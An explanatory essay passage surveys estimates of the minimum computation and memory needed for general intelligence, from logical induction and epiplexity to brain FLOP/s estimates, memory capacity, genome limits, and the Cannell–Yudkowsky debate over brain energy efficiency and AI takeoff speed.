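Suppose the reasoner goes through distant digits of π one after another and, for each, sets a price of 50 cents on shares in the statement that the digit is a 7. A trader can keep selling these shares forever, gaining 50 cents about nine times out of ten. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner has to set prices that approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better.

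Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It considers more and more traders as the days pass, and each day searches for prices at which they cannot collectively make a profit. The algorithm proves that a logical inductor can exist, but its search is far too slow for practical use. The criterion sets no deadline for good beliefs. A reasoner whose prices are nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days can still meet it, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time.

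No logical inductor can set its prices in polynomial time. Suppose one could, and consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A polynomial-time trader could compute the price in advance, work out whether the statement was true, and buy shares in the statement or its negation accordingly. To withstand this trader, the inductor would eventually have to price the true side near one dollar. But if the statement is priced near one dollar, it is false, and if its negation is priced near one dollar, the statement is priced near zero and is therefore true. So a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it has to withstand.

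### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a paper from January, measure what a computationally limited observer can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

- X is the data, for example a whole training set.
- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help.

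The epiplexity of X is the length of the chosen program, and it measures the patterns the observer can find. The time-bounded entropy of X is the second term, and it measures what still looks random.

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, ignores computing limits. Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a random 128-bit key into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 128 bits, because the key determines the whole output. For an observer with limited computing time and no key, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is almost zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for polynomial-time observers and keys of growing length.

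In one experiment, language models were given a starting row of 64 cells, each on or off, and trained to predict the row after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under rule 15, they learned the task quickly and stored little. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they improved steadily and epiplexity was much higher, although the rule is as short as the other two.

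A further experiment with rule 54, relevant to the trade between memory and operations, compared two types of model. One predicted the final row directly, and the other worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing, the direct model did better, and its estimated program length grew at first as it learned more about the patterns, presumably how they move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, with a much shorter estimated program, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. The smallest program for a task can therefore depend heavily on how many operations the machine can perform, even if the task has a very short description.

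They also trained models on chess games. For some models, the data listed the moves and then the final position, and for others it gave the final position first. The second order was harder to predict, but the models acquired more structure from it. After further training, the models trained on the second order were clearly better than the others at judging who was winning and about equally good at chess puzzles. Among the kinds of data compared, English text had the highest epiplexity and small photographs had the lowest. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs looked random.

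These measurements don't establish a minimum program length. Finzi and colleagues estimate the length from how the model's prediction error falls during training, and their two methods often give estimates that differ several-fold. A better training method might find a shorter program. Even the exact epiplexity would be the length of the program with the lowest total of program length and prediction error, so a shorter program might still predict well enough for a particular purpose.

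The one lower bound they prove is that, if one-way functions exist, there are sources of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof works by counting and does not identify any such source, so nobody can use it to bound the program length needed for language or vision.

### What each theory guarantees

| Theory | Guarantee | Cost of using it | Lower bound |
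|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's search | Solves checkable problems within a constant factor of the best time | Up to about 2^ℓ × t steps | None |
| AIXItl | Justifies claims as high as any program within its limits that has the required proof | Of order 2^l × t steps per action, plus the search for proofs | None |
| Speed prior of Filan and colleagues | Learns every source that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Doubly exponential time with the known method | Computing the prior takes more than polynomial time |
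| Bounded optimality | Defines the best program for a machine and its environments | A search through programs, quick only in simple cases | Only for a fixed list of components, as in the mail sorter |
| Resource rationality | Picks the best strategy from an assumed list | Depends on the list and the assumed costs | None |
| Logical induction | Prevents fast traders from making unlimited profits at limited risk | No practical algorithm | Setting the prices takes more than polynomial time |
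| Epiplexity | Separates learnable patterns from apparent randomness | Training many networks, which gives only estimates | Proportional to log n bits for some sources, if one-way functions exist |

The bounds for the speed prior and logical induction hold because each method must work even on programs that run a copy of it, so they are poor evidence of how much computing human intelligence needs. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by fixing the environments in advance, but establishing a minimum then means proving that no program on any smaller machine reaches the target score. For vision, nobody has proved that the task needs more computing than it takes to read the input.

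## How many operations and how much memory the brain uses

No theorem gives a useful minimum, so people who want a number usually start from the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he compares the task to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge already crosses the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the count does not show the smallest number that would work. Measuring the brain can likewise give only an upper bound on what intelligence needs.

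Neurons do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, so every estimate of the brain in FLOP/s requires converting what neurons do into an equivalent number of floating-point operations. If the conversion is wrong, the estimate may not even be a correct upper bound on the computing needed for general intelligence.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that estimates how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate the signals between neurons. A neuron sends a signal by firing, which means producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, that travels to its synapses. The calculation has three parts:

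- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
- Imitating the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations.

Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and 10 operations per spike, the result is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

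A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within that range too, and that other processes, such as slower chemical signals, add little.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This range matches 86 billion neurons each firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the most their recovery time allows, with 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike. The same calculation with Carlsmith's firing rates gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

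### Other ways to estimate the operations

A second method estimates the computing needed to match a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Scaling up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina does much more than that, and estimates based on neural networks that predict its output range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

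The visual cortex can serve the same purpose. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10⁹ operations per image. People can recognise ten images a second, a rate at which the network would need 10¹⁰ operations a second. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith guesses that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme guesses give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so they are weak support for the first method.

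His third method uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict limit for the brain, because a brain need not erase bits the way ordinary arithmetic does.

The fourth compares how fast brains and computers move information around. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain no better at this than one graphics processor of the time, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, multiplied its estimate of the brain's communication by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight supercomputers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That ratio reflects how engineers balance supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect brains to share it.

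Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. He warns that the experts he interviewed may lean towards low figures. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory to keep its processors busy, but not the enormous amount that a look-up table would need.

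More recent estimates still differ. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) relies on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ and notes that published figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The range is far wider for emulation, which means copying a particular brain in detail. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a 2008 study estimated that emulation would take from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending largely on how much detail the copy includes.

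*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10¹⁵ and raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It treats the result as the minimum for running AI on the hardest tasks. Assuming that real machines will be less efficient than brains does not turn an upper bound into a minimum, though the assumption may be sensible for forecasting costs.

### One gaming computer

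Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He considers an AI that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, after engineers have had about three years to make it efficient. He gives a 75 per cent probability that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run this AI at human speed. The computer's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

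He puts the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. He uses Carlsmith's method with 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one spike a second and one operation per spike. He thinks one operation is plausible because in one model of the neuron, nearby synapses work together as a simple logic gate. Any group of ten nearby synapses firing at once can trigger a response, and a program could check for this without multiplying and adding numbers for every synapse.

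Byrnes also argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to do what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. A later addition to the post gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 million cycles a second. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful simulation of it run at full speed on a computer with 3 billion cycles a second, though less faithful simulations had run the same games well in the 1990s on computers with 25 million.

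This is a good reason to expect that a sensible program needs fewer operations than a neuron-by-neuron model, but it does not show how many fewer. The programmers of the fast imitations knew what the games were supposed to do, but nobody knows what most of the brain is supposed to do. Byrnes guesses about a 100-fold saving and says he offers no justification for it. His estimate of 10¹⁴ does not depend on this saving.

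Other researchers think 10¹⁴ is too low. The researcher davidad argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Jacob Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second but points out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense grid representing them would be mostly zeros and take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to process. The card would also have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory, and it can fetch only 10¹². By that measure, a brain-sized network would need 100 cards.

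Cannell's calculation shows how badly the brain's circuit fits a graphics card. Byrnes replies that a program doesn't have to copy the circuit and could, for example, use serial numbers where the brain uses patterns of active neurons. This reply is reasonable if someone finds such a program. Cannell's own estimate per mind is not so different from Byrnes's, because many copies can share one network. In the discussion of his post *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*, he estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run about 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network. That averages one processor per copy, but a single copy could not run on just one processor.

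Byrnes compares his figure with the median forecast of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 108 people on the website Metaculus, and considers theirs at least 3,000 times too high. The median had fallen only to 1.6 × 10¹⁷ by September 2025 on what appears to be the same question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019). In Metaculus's *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?*, the middle half of the combined forecast runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹, a factor of about 150,000. Byrnes suggests that some forecasters may expect no important improvements in software. He adds that the Metaculus test is much easier than doing science like von Neumann, so a huge, inefficient system might pass it first.

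### How much a person remembers

Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* estimates a synapse's raw capacity at 5 to 10 bits, divides by ten to allow for redundancy, and multiplies by 10¹⁵ synapses. The result, about 10¹⁵ bits or 100 terabytes, is the lower of the two figures in the 2010 thread.

Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, or roughly a thousandth of a bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. He started from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which he thought engineers could compress to 100 gigabytes. He guessed that it held 100 times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any person, so a person would have about 1 gigabyte of it. If this takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated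 that storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives the same total, and even this rate seemed too high to him.

A commenter objected that the first argument assumes a 2022 language model already contained everything needed for human-level language, which is the hardest part of the question. The objection is fair, and the factor of 100 is also only a guess.

If so little information is there, the brain must have some other use for so many synapses. Part of Byrnes's explanation is that the brain can do little weight sharing, so the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately in each small part of the visual field. Synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

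In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text would take about 3 gigabytes if Peek stored it efficiently, and possibly much more otherwise. Peek's case shows that one brain could hold gigabytes of text, but not that intelligence requires this, since most people cannot memorise even one book. The commenter also said that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he had read.

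Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his conclusion about the gaming computer. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of it would have to stay in slower storage. That might be acceptable, because people use only a small part of what they know at any moment and often need a hint to recall the rest.

### Thomas Landauer's measurements

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much people remember rather than count their synapses. (The minimum energy for erasing a bit is named after a different Landauer, Rolf.) *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) describes and criticises Thomas Landauer's method.

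Landauer asked people to guess words missing from a passage of prose. They guessed 48 per cent correctly if they had never seen the passage, and 63 per cent if they had read it before. He took log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits, as the amount they had remembered per word. At their reading speed, this came to 1.2 bits a second. A similar test with pictures gave 2.3 bits a second. At 2 bits a second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would take in a few billion bits over 70 years. After allowing for forgetting, Landauer estimated that a person retains about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

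Smith argues that Landauer's use of guessing rates underestimates the information in a word. Suppose a reader can guess half the words with certainty, and each of the others could equally well be any of 64 words. The reader guesses about half of all the words correctly, which Landauer would count as 1 bit per word, but the average is 3 bits. Using better measurements of how predictable English is, Smith raises the total to about 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes.

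Even the corrected figure covers only what people absorb in ordinary reading and looking, not skills such as walking or using a tool. Smith also notes that the brain may use ten bits of storage for every useful bit. People with exceptional memories set a higher minimum for what some brains can hold. The Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews, memorised the 5,422 pages of the Babylonian Talmud, whose text takes at least about 2 × 10⁷ bits to store even with good compression.

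Smith's highest figure, 10¹³ bits, is based on a woman called Elizabeth, who reportedly memorised an image of a million random dots well enough to combine it with another image hours later. He supposes she could have done this every 15 minutes for 50 years and kept every image. Nobody tested this assumption, and she may have remembered only some of the dots.

Estimates for ordinary people therefore range from 10⁹ bits for what they learn to 10¹⁵ bits for what their synapses could store. Smith's figure of 10¹⁰ bits would support the 2010 critic's bet on a factor of at least 10,000 if a program not much larger than a person's knowledge could also use that knowledge at human speed.

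### Why compact storage may cost operations

Cannell doubts that such a program would be fast enough, arguing that compressing a memory makes it slower to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it must use all its parameters to work out a single point. A program with a much larger table can go almost directly to the right entry. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because they save operations, and a 10-gigabyte mind would need many more operations per thought than the brain does.

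Byrnes answers that the brain should then do more thinking per operation than a compact language model, but that it does not seem to. He assumes that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, is roughly equivalent to 0.3 seconds of thought. If a tenth of a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does similar work, it uses 3 × 10¹² operations in that time, ten times as many. Cannell's recount gives about 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. The comparison is inconclusive because nobody knows whether the GPT-3 computation is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of thought.

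Cannell also suggests that the brain needs a large network because it learns from little data. He estimates that GPT-3 saw nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person does. His suggestion fits the theorems of Brown and colleagues, in which a learner with few examples must store details that a learner with many can discard. Byrnes has since accepted the related point that the cortex may keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case the evidence for one of them builds up. A system that has finished learning could drop most of these hypotheses, so the minimum memory may be much smaller after learning than during it.

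The brain also provides an upper bound on the operations needed for learning. If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, a person can learn to do an adult's work in twenty years with about 6 × 10²³ operations, a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. But a child does not start from nothing, because evolution has already supplied the design of the brain.

### What fits in the genome

The human genome limits how much of that design can be innate. It holds about 6.5 × 10⁹ bits (800 megabytes), or one bit for every 15,000 synapses if the brain has 10¹⁴. That is too little to specify each connection, so genes can only provide rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience determine the rest.

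Smith tried to find how much of this information matters. He treats 98 per cent of the genome as junk, which leaves about 10⁸ bits. He then argues that development depends only on how the chemicals in a cell affect one another, and estimates the length of a description of that network:

1. List about 33,000 important chemicals, and for each one record the two others that affect it most directly.
2. Add numbers for the strength of each effect, accurate to about 11 per cent, and for the amount of each chemical at the start.
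3. The total is 2.4 million bits, or 300 kilobytes. If the separate pieces of each gene count as different chemicals, it is 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes.
4. Human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98 per cent alike, so take 2 per cent of the total.

This gives 6 or 81 kilobytes, which Smith offers as an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of human intelligence, accurate to within a factor of four. The last step is a mistake for estimating the length of a complete program, because it measures only what has to be added to an ape. A program that builds a mind from nothing also needs the 98 per cent that people share with chimpanzees. The totals in step 3 are more relevant, although they rest on guesses such as two influences per chemical.

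Even these totals cover only the instructions for growing a newborn. A computer following those instructions would have to simulate the chemistry of a developing body, which would take an enormous number of operations, and then raise the simulated child. Smith stresses that much of the information has to come from outside, since a few days to months of reading and listening supply more than his whole network contains. The genome is therefore good evidence that a short program can produce intelligence given enough time and experience, but it doesn't show much about how small a fast, educated adult mind could be.

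### A chip from 1982

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the charity that the 2010 LessWrong post criticised, made two far more extreme claims in a discussion that Byrnes quotes. He said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that he would not be surprised if human engineers, after a hundred or a thousand years, could do it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

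The 286 was too slow for human-level vision with a million-pixel camera. It typically ran at around 10 million cycles a second and needed at least two cycles for an addition, so it could not add up a million pixel values ten times a second. This does not rule out general intelligence on a 286, since blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. A camera with 10,000 pixels would also need only about 100,000 additions a second at the same rate.

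Byrnes's stronger objection is that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind with so little knowledge to act like a person. Landauer's estimate that people remember 125 megabytes is among the lowest, and it is still about eight times what the chip can address. A hard disk could hold more but would be slow to read, and Byrnes doubts that the chip is fast enough to work facts out again whenever it needs them.

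The computer from 1995 is harder to rule out, because its disk could hold the amount of information Landauer estimated. It performed very roughly 10⁸ operations a second, a millionth of what Byrnes allows for the brain. No known theorem rules out general intelligence on such a computer, but the only support for the idea is Yudkowsky's confidence in how far software can improve.

### Chess and insect brains

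Chess is one reason to take such large savings seriously. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that people once thought chess demanded a great deal of intelligence, yet a machine with much less computing power than an insect's brain can beat any human player. He thought it conceivable that a brain no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both.

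The comparison depends on how each insect neuron is modeled. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a fruit fly's brain needs 10⁹ FLOP/s and a honeybee's 10¹⁰ if each neuron is modeled as a simple unit. With a detailed electrical model of each neuron, the estimate for the fruit fly rises to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain.

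Byrnes checks the claim by comparing stored numbers. He estimates that a neural network that plays chess better than any person has fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has about a billion synapses. Comparing operations supports the claim less well. Such a network reuses most of its parameters for each of the 64 squares, so judging one position takes up to 6 × 10⁹ operations, and the program judges many positions before each move. But older kinds of chess program need far less computation. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament against strong human players on a mobile phone with about half a billion processor cycles a second.

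Even by Byrnes's low estimate, the human brain uses at least 100,000 times as many operations as necessary to play chess. Chess is unusually favourable to machines, because the rules are short and the board shows everything a player needs to know. Science also depends on a large store of knowledge and on deciding which questions to ask. Christiano agrees that people make better use of their brains in science than in chess, but notes that nobody knows how much better.

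### Whether evolution had time to find the minimum

Byrnes partly agrees with the 2010 commenter that evolution had time to bring the brain close to the minimum. When people propose a better way for a mind to work, he usually thinks the brain already does it or does something better. He estimates that leaving out functions an AI would not need, such as smell, would reduce the resources required by about a factor of two.

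Carlsmith lists several reasons why the brain may still be far from the minimum. It has to fit inside a skull, grow from a single cell, run on little energy and work with slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never start again with a new design. Some brain circuits may exist only because of these limits. Byrnes believes that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, largely compensates for slow nerve signals. A computer with fast wires might not need an equivalent.

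Selection also acted on particular tasks. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did either badly were less likely to survive. This long history is a fairly good reason to expect vision and movement to be efficient, given the parts evolution had to use. Science is only a few centuries old, and humans have hardly evolved since it began, so evolutionary history is a poor reason to expect the brain to do mathematics or engineering with close to the fewest possible operations.

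Whether the commenter was right may therefore depend on which tasks count as general intelligence. Carlsmith reports that Christiano, despite his view of chess, expects that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximum efficiency and uses most of its resources on them. Carlsmith did not investigate whether such tasks exist. If the definition of general intelligence includes even one of them, the minimum cannot be far below what the brain uses. If it covers only science, engineering and similar work, an efficient visual system would not rule out a much smaller machine.

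## Energy limits and the efficiency of the brain

Nobody knows which human abilities, if any, evolution made nearly as efficient as possible. Some people have therefore looked for a limit in physics, which sets a minimum energy for certain steps in a computation.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Before an erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states of the machine have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the machine and its surroundings together cannot shrink, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The least heat per erased bit is

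k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit. If 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses every second, that is nearly 70 million erasures for each spike at each synapse. A computer that worked at this limit and erased 100 bits for each of these events would need less than two millionths of the brain's power.

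The brain looks extremely wasteful by this measure. In *Brain Efficiency*, a 2022 post, Jacob Cannell argues that the comparison is unfair. He instead compares the brain with the best ordinary computer that could run on about 10 watts, his figure for the brain. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, and he argues they need far more energy than the Landauer limit to work reliably, send signals and stay cool.

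### Reliability and precision

Heat can randomly flip a stored bit unless the bit has enough energy to resist. Cannell measures this energy in electronvolts, each 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A switch goes wrong 49 per cent of the time with 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer minimum at room temperature, and 1 per cent of the time with 0.1. For high reliability, he allows 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the minimum.

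Synapses also vary in strength, so Cannell treats a spike's effect at a synapse as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. An analogue device, which represents a number by an amount of something such as charge, gets this precision by using many particles so that their random errors average out. He estimates that each multiplication needs about 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second, that takes about 0.1 to 1 watt. He says that about the same number of ions cross the membrane of a real synapse when a signal arrives.

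*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the forum member DaemonicSigil, disputes both steps. Storing a bit reliably takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Erasing two 8-bit numbers takes at most 0.32 electronvolts, while DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's figure for multiplying them at about 6,000. The lower figure assumes that the machine erases nothing in the intermediate steps, which no practical multiplier achieves.

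Cannell replied that every conventional computer loses all the energy it uses to represent a bit, and that the Landauer minimum applies only to erasures that are infinitely slow or too unreliable to be useful. He is right about present chips, but a sufficiently slow erasure can be both reliable and close to the minimum. The extra energy use therefore comes from how engineers build computers and how fast they run them.

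### The dispute with Yudkowsky

The argument had become heated in April 2023, when Cannell published *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and Cannell called this a basic misunderstanding. Another forum member then posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, offering a reward for checking Cannell's physics, and Yudkowsky joined the discussion.

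Yudkowsky pointed out that a synapse passes on a spike by releasing about 10,000 molecules, which cells then have to pump back. Cells also have to pump out the thousands of ions that flow in through the membrane. He could not see how this process could be within a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit.

The total energy per spike supports the same conclusion. If 10 watts supports 80 billion neurons that each fire once every two seconds, the brain uses about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike. This is about 6 × 10¹⁰ times kT, the typical energy of random heat motion. The figure includes the energy used to keep the cells alive, and one spike reaches over a thousand synapses, but the brain still uses tens of millions of kT per synapse reached.

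Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. It stores a strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts it as the brain learns. By his estimate, ideal electronic parts would need about 100,000 electronvolts per event to do this, which comes to 1.6 watts at 10¹⁴ events a second.

Yudkowsky thought it made no sense for one rough multiplication to need so much energy. Cannell replied that he was not certain that synapses are almost as efficient as physically possible. He claimed that the brain makes a reasonably good trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy. This claim is far more plausible, but it does not show that the brain is near a thermodynamic limit.

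### Moving signals along wires

Cannell thinks sending signals probably uses more energy than the calculations themselves. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At 0.1 electronvolts per tile, it takes about 10. Real chips fall roughly in this range.

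For the brain, he assumes that each nerve fibre carries 10 bits a second and calculates that reliable signalling takes about 1 watt. This implies about a million kilometres of fibre. Estimates of the brain's actual power use are within about a factor of ten of 1 watt, so he concludes that its wiring is close to the limit for its layout.

He also argues that the brain's layout is good. A graphics processor keeps its stored numbers in separate memory about 3 centimetres away. If it had to fetch 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths 100 times a second, moving them would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this transfer by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it.

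DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could recover the energy used to launch the drive by slowing it down. Byrnes (2023) explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why chips lose so much more. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as they need to.

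Byrnes suggests ways to avoid this, such as tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor, or mechanical switches that work at very low voltages. He thinks these would be very hard to build on a real chip, but knows of no physical law against them. He also rejects treating a wire as a row of separate bits. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no part has to erase an old bit to copy a new one.

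Another participant, spxtr, offered an ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation for a 100-metre cable that receives 1 watt of signal power. The cable loses 0.906 watts as heat, and enough signal reaches the far end to carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than the lower of Cannell's two figures.

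The cable is a few centimetres thick, too thick to wire a chip or a brain. This fits Cannell's broader claim that low-loss wires must be much larger or slower, but the cable still refutes the tile model as a general physical limit. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest, had given a talk on Cannell's view and became much more sceptical of it during the debate. He described his assessment as a layman's, and still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

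### Cooling, size and speed

Cannell estimates that a computer equivalent to the brain could have a tenth of the brain's radius, or perhaps a hundredth, if heat were not a problem. He treats the brain as releasing 10 watts from a surface of 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre. If it could lose this heat only by radiation, it would be hot enough to boil blood. With a tenth of the radius and the same power, its area would be 100 times smaller and its temperature would be about 1,180 kelvins. With a hundredth of the radius, its temperature would be about 3,750 kelvins.

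These temperatures are a poor guide to real brains or computers, because neither cools itself mainly by radiation. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a heatsink or liquid carries it away from a chip. Roughly three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through a person's brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warms it by only about 0.4 degrees. One critic calculated that a smaller brain need not get hotter, since shorter wires use less energy and heat travels a shorter distance to the surface. Cannell replied that halving the radius leaves a quarter of the surface for heat to escape through, while shorter wires reduce the heat by at most half. The critic had admitted being unsure about part of the calculation. But a colder coolant would also help remove the heat, so Cannell's temperatures do not establish a minimum size.

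His argument about speed is stronger. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Power use rises in proportion to speed, so if a copy of the brain's circuit needed 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second, it would need 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. With fixed power, a designer can run a small memory fast or a large one slowly. Cannell thinks a learning animal does better with the large memory, because it has to store what it learns over a lifetime.

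### How much room is left for a fast takeoff

Cannell wanted to assess how quickly AI could surpass people. His follow-up post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues against a takeoff in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days or hours. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, computers that matched its efficiency could still become about a million times more efficient. At the pace of 2022 this would take perhaps two decades, and AI systems that designed better hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, little room for improvement will remain once computers match it, so the takeoff will be slower.

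He estimates that the graphics processors of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits. He notes that a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency is about the gap between the 286 chip and the RTX 4090, which took 40 years to close. Even so, he expects enormous changes. He thinks that once engineers know how the brain learns, large groups of graphics processors could run brain-sized agents on about a kilowatt per agent. Later hardware might need only 10 watts per agent, which would allow up to a trillion of them.

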